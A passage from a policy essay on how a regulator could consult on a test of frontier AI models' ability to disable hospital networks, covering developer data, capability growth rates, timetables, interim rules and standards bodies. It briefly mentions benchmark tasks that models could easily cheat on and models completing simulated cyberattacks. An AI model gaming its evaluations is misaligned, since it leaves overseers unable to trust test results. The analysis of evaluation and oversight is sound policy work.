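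Replication can confirm that a model completed 60 exercises, but not that 60 is the right threshold or that completing the exercises has much to do with disabling a hospital. If the test is flawed, a second team that uses it will get the same wrong answer.

For the example rule, a regulator could reasonably publish the scoring method, trial results, error rates, costs and rejected alternatives. It could also give vetted reviewers the full set of exercises and have an outsider draw a random sample. If the threshold depends on a trial result, the regulator could have that result replicated too. Undertakings suit a developer's confidential data better than they suit the exercises, because a rival's engineer who learns how the developer's model scored can't use that to make her own model fail the test.

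### When developers hold most of the data

Even if all of that were published, consultees would be in unequal positions. A developer could run the sample exercises on its unreleased models and estimate whether they would pass. It could also report how many harmless versions the test had flagged, and a hospital could not check that number.

Suppose a developer has tested 40 harmless versions of a model and two scored above 60, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If it reports only those two and eight others, the rate appears to be 20 per cent. In the example with 1,000 releases, this would raise the expected number of harmless models delayed from 45 to 180 and make the rule look far too strict. Similar selective reporting has happened with an ordinary benchmark. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study reporting that a leading developer tested 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking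 site, then published the top scorer.

Regulators still have good reason to rely on developers' expertise. Developers know which instructions and tools get the most out of their models, and they have seen tests fail in ways that outsiders have not. Khan says that evaluating frontier models requires access, methods and talent that the American government does not have, though it could acquire them. This seems slightly too strong, since CAISI already evaluates frontier models, though it depends on developers' cooperation. A regulator that ignored developers might adopt a useless test that their engineers could have warned it about.

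The case against letting developers set the test is that they gain from a weak one. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that developers' knowledge should inform federal rules but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". It says that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways round them in the past two years. Khan responds more generally to OpenAI's proposal that CAISI develop its methods together with the companies it measures. She argues that a body that keeps updating its own standards is continuously open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology, and she thinks open public consultation helps to prevent capture.

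In practice, it can be hard to tell whether developers are informing a test or setting it. If the only available trial results come from three developers, a regulator that follows the evidence will end up with the test those developers want. The regulator could require any developer who submits results to also report every version it tested, the number of attempts and the full settings. It should publish as much of this as it can and have someone outside the company repeat a few of the runs.

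American law gives agencies little incentive to ask developers for full test results. The D.C. Circuit accepts that an agency need not obtain and publish the data behind every study it relies on, and it criticizes agencies most harshly when they have the data and withhold it. A regulator that accepted a developer's two-page summary might therefore have less to disclose than one that demanded the full results. It would also be less able to respond if a security firm commented that the summary was wrong.

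Consultees can produce some evidence without any developer's help. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the weights, and run the sample exercises on it. A university could measure how the score changes between one attempt and fifty, and a security firm could check whether models that do well on the exercises also do well against realistic copies of hospital networks. Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so the results would not settle where the threshold should be. But if the regulator published the software for running the test along with the samples, outsiders could use their results to challenge the number of attempts and the link between score and harm.

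## When to consult, and for how long, when models change within months

A university that wants to run sample exercises before commenting on a draft rule needs several weeks. Developers may release better models in the meantime, so some people doubt that a regulator of frontier AI has time to wait for comments at all.

### The objection from speed

Researchers often measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. They define the length by how long a human expert takes, not by how long the model runs. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons for software tasks. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated from METR's data that the horizon at 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability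 advancing?*

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(5.06/4.2), or about 2.3, during a 22-week rule-making (about 5.06 months), and by a factor of about 7 during a one-year rule-making. If the best model could complete one-hour tasks when the regulator began, its successors could complete tasks of about 2 hours 18 minutes after 22 weeks and about seven hours after a year.

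Other measurements give different results. AISI has also measured horizons on its own hacking tasks, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar study by the firm Lyptus Research.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in 22 weeks | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, as AISI read them | 4.2 months | 2.3 times | 7.2 times |
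| The same, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 4 months | 2.4 times | 8 times |
| AISI's hacking tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.1 times | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research's hacking tasks, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.9 times | 4.3 times |
| AISI's hacking tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |

The pace of change may also be increasing. METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, by the company's own index of benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and the models responsible were unreleased. A regulator that consults on evidence from public models may therefore start with outdated evidence.

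In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, says there is a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. A regulator that started a 22-week process at the beginning of that period would finish about a month before the period ended. The article describes such short forecasts as unusual even among people who worry about catastrophic risk.

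The measurements have limits that matter to a rule-maker. AISI says its curve is not a prediction. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and it had not measured several recent models when it last updated the page. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update of 20 November, that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator may therefore be as unsure about what models can do today as about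 how far they will improve in 22 weeks.

A model with a sevenfold longer time horizon is not necessarily seven times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Work outside benchmarks is also messier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of only about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. But progress on real work is also fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October.

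These limits make the date of any danger very uncertain, but they are little reason to expect a regulator's test to keep working. The exercises in the example rule are self-contained and easy to score, like benchmark tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even with a deliberately low cap on the text it could process. If the rule's exercises became that easy, nearly every new frontier model would complete 60 of them and face a delay, whether or not it was dangerous.

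### The harm a hasty test can do

A test adopted quickly is also more likely to be wrong, and even specialists need several attempts to get one right. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it generally changed or removed those that had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or that models could easily cheat on (METR 2026). In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. METR could make these corrections by updating a web page, but a regulator would have to amend a rule.

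Bad rules can also stay in force after officials have given up on them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports, but formally rescinded it only in November 2026, nearly two years after that administration left office. A testing rule would probably be at least as hard to remove, because testing firms would earn money from it and officials would fear blame if a dangerous model appeared soon after they dropped it.

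Whether a bad test is better than none depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose a hasty test works no better than drawing lots and delays 30 per cent of all releases. If ten models in 100 are dangerous, it delays three dangerous models and 27 harmless ones on average. Someone who thinks that releasing one dangerous model is as bad as delaying 20 harmless ones would prefer this test to none, because 3 × 20 is more than 27. If only two in 100 are dangerous, the test delays 0.6 dangerous models and 29.4 harmless ones on average, and the same person would reject it, because 0.6 × 20 is less than 29.4. For that person, the test is better than none only if more than about one model in 21 is dangerous.

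Speed can therefore matter more than accuracy when the danger is great enough. But a regulator with good evidence of such a danger could delay every release for a few weeks and say openly why. The delay would stop all ten dangerous models instead of three, and it would avoid giving hospitals false confidence in models that had passed a useless test.

### A timetable of 22 weeks

For the example rule, a regulator could consult properly in about five months:

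| Step | Weeks | Choice still open | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on the problem and options | 1–3 | Whether to require a test at all, and for which harm | Formative stage |
| Writing and publishing the draft and its evidence | 4–6 | Which test, number of attempts and threshold to propose | Sufficient reasons |
| Comment period | 7–15 | Everything in the draft, including whether to drop it | Formative stage and adequate time |
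| Analysis of comments | 16–19 | The same choices, and whether to run more trials | Conscientious consideration |
| Published response | 20–21 | Correction of errors, and whether to consult again | Conscientious consideration |
| Decision | 22 | Whether to adopt, amend or drop the rule | Conscientious consideration |

The early paper is short, and people get only three weeks to answer it, because they can comment again on the draft. Under the English nuclear power ruling, the regulator could not treat replies to this paper as consultation on the test. The paper would still be useful, because a hospital could argue for a different approach, such as limiting who may use a risky model, before officials had spent weeks designing exercises. It should also announce the dates of the main comment period so that charities and hospital associations can arrange meetings.

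Three weeks is enough to write the draft only if trial runs have already begun, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a single model. The nine-week comment period is three days longer than the 60 days New York requires for state rules. It might still be too short, as eight weeks was in *Clifford*, if the documents were difficult or the regulator had given no warning. Four weeks for analysis is one week more than the EU code's drafters had after their first draft, and those three weeks proved too short.

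Officials would publish their response to comments a week before the decision, as a recommendation to the decision-maker. Commenters could then point out any misunderstanding of their arguments while a correction might still affect the outcome. After the decision, an American agency would normally have to wait at least another 30 days before the rule took effect.

Shortening the comment period would bring only a modest gain. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, cutting the period from 63 days to 30 would reduce the growth in task length during the process from 2.3 times to 1.9. Hospitals and charities would bear most of the burden. Dropping the comment period, analysis and response altogether would reduce the growth to 1.3 times, so the serious alternative to consulting first is to act first and consult afterwards.

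### Ways to act sooner

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to take comments after publishing the November 2026 rule that ended the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule restricts how companies supply Chinese companies with computing power from advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS planned to publish the rule on 19 November, with immediate effect, and to take comments for the next 60 days. The law does not require BIS to consult before it makes export controls, and one argument against doing so was that companies warned of a restriction might rush to ship chips before it applied.

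Earlier comments could also have helped with the decision to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority. BIS's announcement (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so comments sent to BIS will have little effect unless they also reach the people who wrote it.

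An interim version of the hacking test would fail the formative-stage requirement for as long as it lasted, since developers would have to obey it before anyone could comment. The regulator could still consult fairly on the permanent rule if the interim one expired automatically. The interim text would serve as the draft, so the steps from the comment period to the decision would take 16 weeks. An expiry date after 20 weeks would leave four weeks to spare. The expiry date matters because American agencies have often left interim rules in place without finishing the final version. Having to make a new decision by a fixed date also gives officials more reason to read the comments.

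Developers might also hurry to release a new model before an ordinary consultation ended. The regulator could reduce that incentive without an interim rule by proposing that the final rule cover models released after it published the draft.

Another way to save time is to put the lasting duties in the rule and the test methods in an annex with a shorter amendment procedure. The rule would require developers to test whether a model could disable a hospital's network, under conditions that a determined attacker could reproduce, and to delay releasing any dangerous model. The annex would set out the exercises, the number of attempts and the threshold, and the regulator could change it after, say, 30 days of comment. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, wants a similar separation. It praises the FRONTIER Act, the pending American bill, because it would set one public standard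 without fixing a single testing method in law (Fathom, 2026). Under that bill, however, competing private verifiers would refine the methods, so the public might never get to comment on them.

An annex meets the formative-stage requirement only if people can still influence its contents, which may affect outcomes more than the rule itself does. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, or units of text, on each task in its main hacking suite, but allows up to 100 million in its larger simulated attacks. It finds that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Raising the token limit could therefore change many results, just as allowing more attempts could. Before each change to the annex, the regulator could score the same models under the old and new versions. If more than one result in 20 switched between pass and fail, it would consult for the full nine weeks.

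A standing expert panel could advise within days of a new result, and a regulator could ask for its advice before officials had settled on a proposal. Panels therefore allow consultation at the formative stage, but only of their own members. A panel of security engineers can say how many attempts a determined attacker would make, but not how much risk a hospital's patients should bear. A panel also needs its own legal right to information. METR had access to Anthropic because the company allowed it, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's public report, according to Mother Jones. A regulator should publish its panel's advice and still consult everyone else on any change that follows.

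Scheduled reviews let a regulator adopt a rule without claiming that it will last. If task length doubles every 4.2 months, it would grow by a factor of about 2.7 between six-monthly reviews. A review serves the formative stage well only if the regulator is willing to drop the test, rather than just asking how to improve it. Small organisations could not answer a full consultation twice a year, so the regulator might review the exercises every six months and the whole rule once a year, on dates fixed in advance.

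### Evidence of urgency

As with the American good-cause exception, a general trend in benchmark scores should not be enough to justify skipping prior comment. Before it makes an interim rule, the regulator should publish evidence of:

- a specific way in which a model could cause serious harm, based on a test or an incident;
- a reason to expect that harm before an ordinary consultation could finish, such as a planned release;
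- at least some trial results suggesting that the rule would prevent it;
- a reason why a narrower measure, such as an order against one developer, would not be enough.

The FRONTIER Act is a possible template for the narrower measure. It would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a particular frontier model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A regulator with this power could restrict one dangerous model immediately while it consulted on the general rule.

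AISI's test results for a newer version of Mythos Preview would be a good reason to start a consultation at once, but not to skip it. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, but the network was small and undefended, and the model started with access to it. AISI says such results do not establish how the model would perform against defended, real systems. The case for an interim rule would be much stronger if novices using a model had disabled a defended copy of a hospital's network, a second team had repeated the result, and a developer planned to publish a similar model's weights the following month, since nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them.

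### One comment and two answers

Suppose that the regulator has published its trial results with the draft, and that an association of hospitals sends this comment:

> Fourteen of your 100 exercises involve old equipment of the kind our members use. One model in your trials scored 52 overall but completed 13 of those 14. Under your draft, its developer could release it at once. We ask you to delay any model that completes seven or more of those 14.

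A poor answer might read:

> Some respondents raised concerns about the health sector. The regulator takes these concerns very seriously. It set the threshold after careful expert analysis and considers it proportionate. It will keep the matter under review.

The answer is polite but would fit almost any comment from a hospital. It does not show whether an official checked the 13 exercises. A US court might well find that the agency had failed to answer a significant comment.

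A good answer would engage with the calculation:

> The association is right about this model. The draft counted all exercises equally because the regulator expected scores on different types of exercise to rise together. They did for ten of the twelve models in the trials, but not for this one or one other. The final rule therefore also delays any model that completes ten or more of the 14 exercises on old equipment. The regulator chose ten rather than seven because four of the six models that other evidence suggests are harmless completed between seven and nine. Fourteen exercises is a small number, so the regulator will propose more at its first review.

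The regulator rejects part of the request in this answer, and the association may still think that ten is too high, but it can see why the regulator chose that number and what evidence might change it. The regulator would have been just as conscientious if it had checked the figures, found that the association had misread them and kept the draft unchanged.

Developers might object that nobody had warned them about a separate threshold for old equipment, which could be a serious problem under the American "logical outgrowth" test. The regulator could have prevented this problem by asking in the draft whether all exercises should count equally.

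### When a new result should reopen the consultation

In the 22 weeks to 8 May 2026, METR added at least eight models to its tracker. If a regulator reopened its consultation for every new model, it would never finish a rule. But if it ignored everything it learned after the comment period closed, it might adopt a test it already knew had failed.

The regulator should reopen the consultation if a new result could change the answer to a question it asked consultees, or if it intends to rely on the result for an important choice. Suppose the best score in the original trials was 55 and a new model scores 70. If the regulator predicted in its draft that scores would be between 60 and 80 by the time of the decision, people have already had a chance to comment on a rule that delays such a model. If every new model scores above 95, the test no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones,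 and the regulator should ask consultees what to do. It should also reopen the consultation if a model scores only 40 but still disables a realistic copy of a hospital's network, because this undermines the assumed link between score and harm.

Test results should matter more than the product name. AISI got better scores from a newer version of a model it had already tested, and it says that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new release.

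A reopened consultation can be short, because people need to consider only the new evidence and its consequences. Three weeks would often be enough, and earlier comments would still count. To avoid repeated delays, the regulator could announce that it will leave results arriving after week 19 for the first review. It should make an exception for any result suggesting that the rule would do more harm than good.

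### When a standards body writes the test

A regulator may prefer to adopt a test that a standards body has written. People might then comment twice on the same text, once to each organisation, and each could tell them to complain to the other. The two should agree in advance who answers what:

| Comment | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The scoring of one exercise is wrong. | The standards body, with the regulator checking that it did |
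| Two laboratories get different scores for the same model. | The standards body, with the same check |
| Testers should make fifty attempts instead of one. | Both: the standards body on measurement, the regulator on which models the change would delay |
| A threshold of 60 lets too many dangerous models through. | The regulator |
| A small developer cannot afford the test. | The regulator |
| The standard should remain voluntary. | The regulator |

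The regulator can use the standards body's consultation as evidence that specialists have examined the method, but should still hold its own. The standards body decided what would make a good standard, while the regulator is deciding whether to delay products that don't meet it. American agencies must normally take comments on that decision when they write a private standard into a regulation. An English court would probably want evidence that the regulator had itself weighed objections to making the standard binding. EU law leaves more to the standards bodies, since the Commission has no general duty to ask the public again before it publishes a standard's reference.

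How much the regulator can rely on the earlier consultation depends on how the standards body ran it. Consultees should have been able to read the draft for free and see the evidence behind it, and the committee should have answered their comments before it finalised the text. The regulator could place little weight on an enquiry if the committee had put off dealing with comments until the next edition, as CEN and CENELEC have allowed for the European AI standards. It could place even less weight on an ISO or IEC technical specification, which needs no public enquiry.

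People also need to know what is at stake when they comment. A hospital may reasonably ignore a draft of a voluntary standard, then discover two years later that a regulator wants to make it binding. A regulator that plans to do this should say so before the enquiry on the draft opens. If it learns of the standard only later, it should consider technical objections even if the committee has already rejected similar ones. If a security firm shows that an exercise in the standard is faulty, the regulator can't just refer the firm to the committee, because the regulator would be the one delaying models based on that exercise. It could adopt the standard without the exercise, or wait for a correction.

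The regulator's consultation can overlap with the standards body's to save time. ISO, IEC and the European bodies keep enquiries open for at least 12 weeks, and during that period the regulator could ask for comments on the threshold, the cost and which developers to cover. If the standards committee then changed the method in a way that affected the threshold, the regulator would consult again briefly on that change.

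The regulation should name a specific edition of the standard. If it referred to the standard "as amended", the committee could change which models faced a delay without anyone consulting the people affected. The regulator could name the edition in the annex and adopt a new one through the annex's 30-day procedure, or take the full nine weeks if the new edition would change many results.
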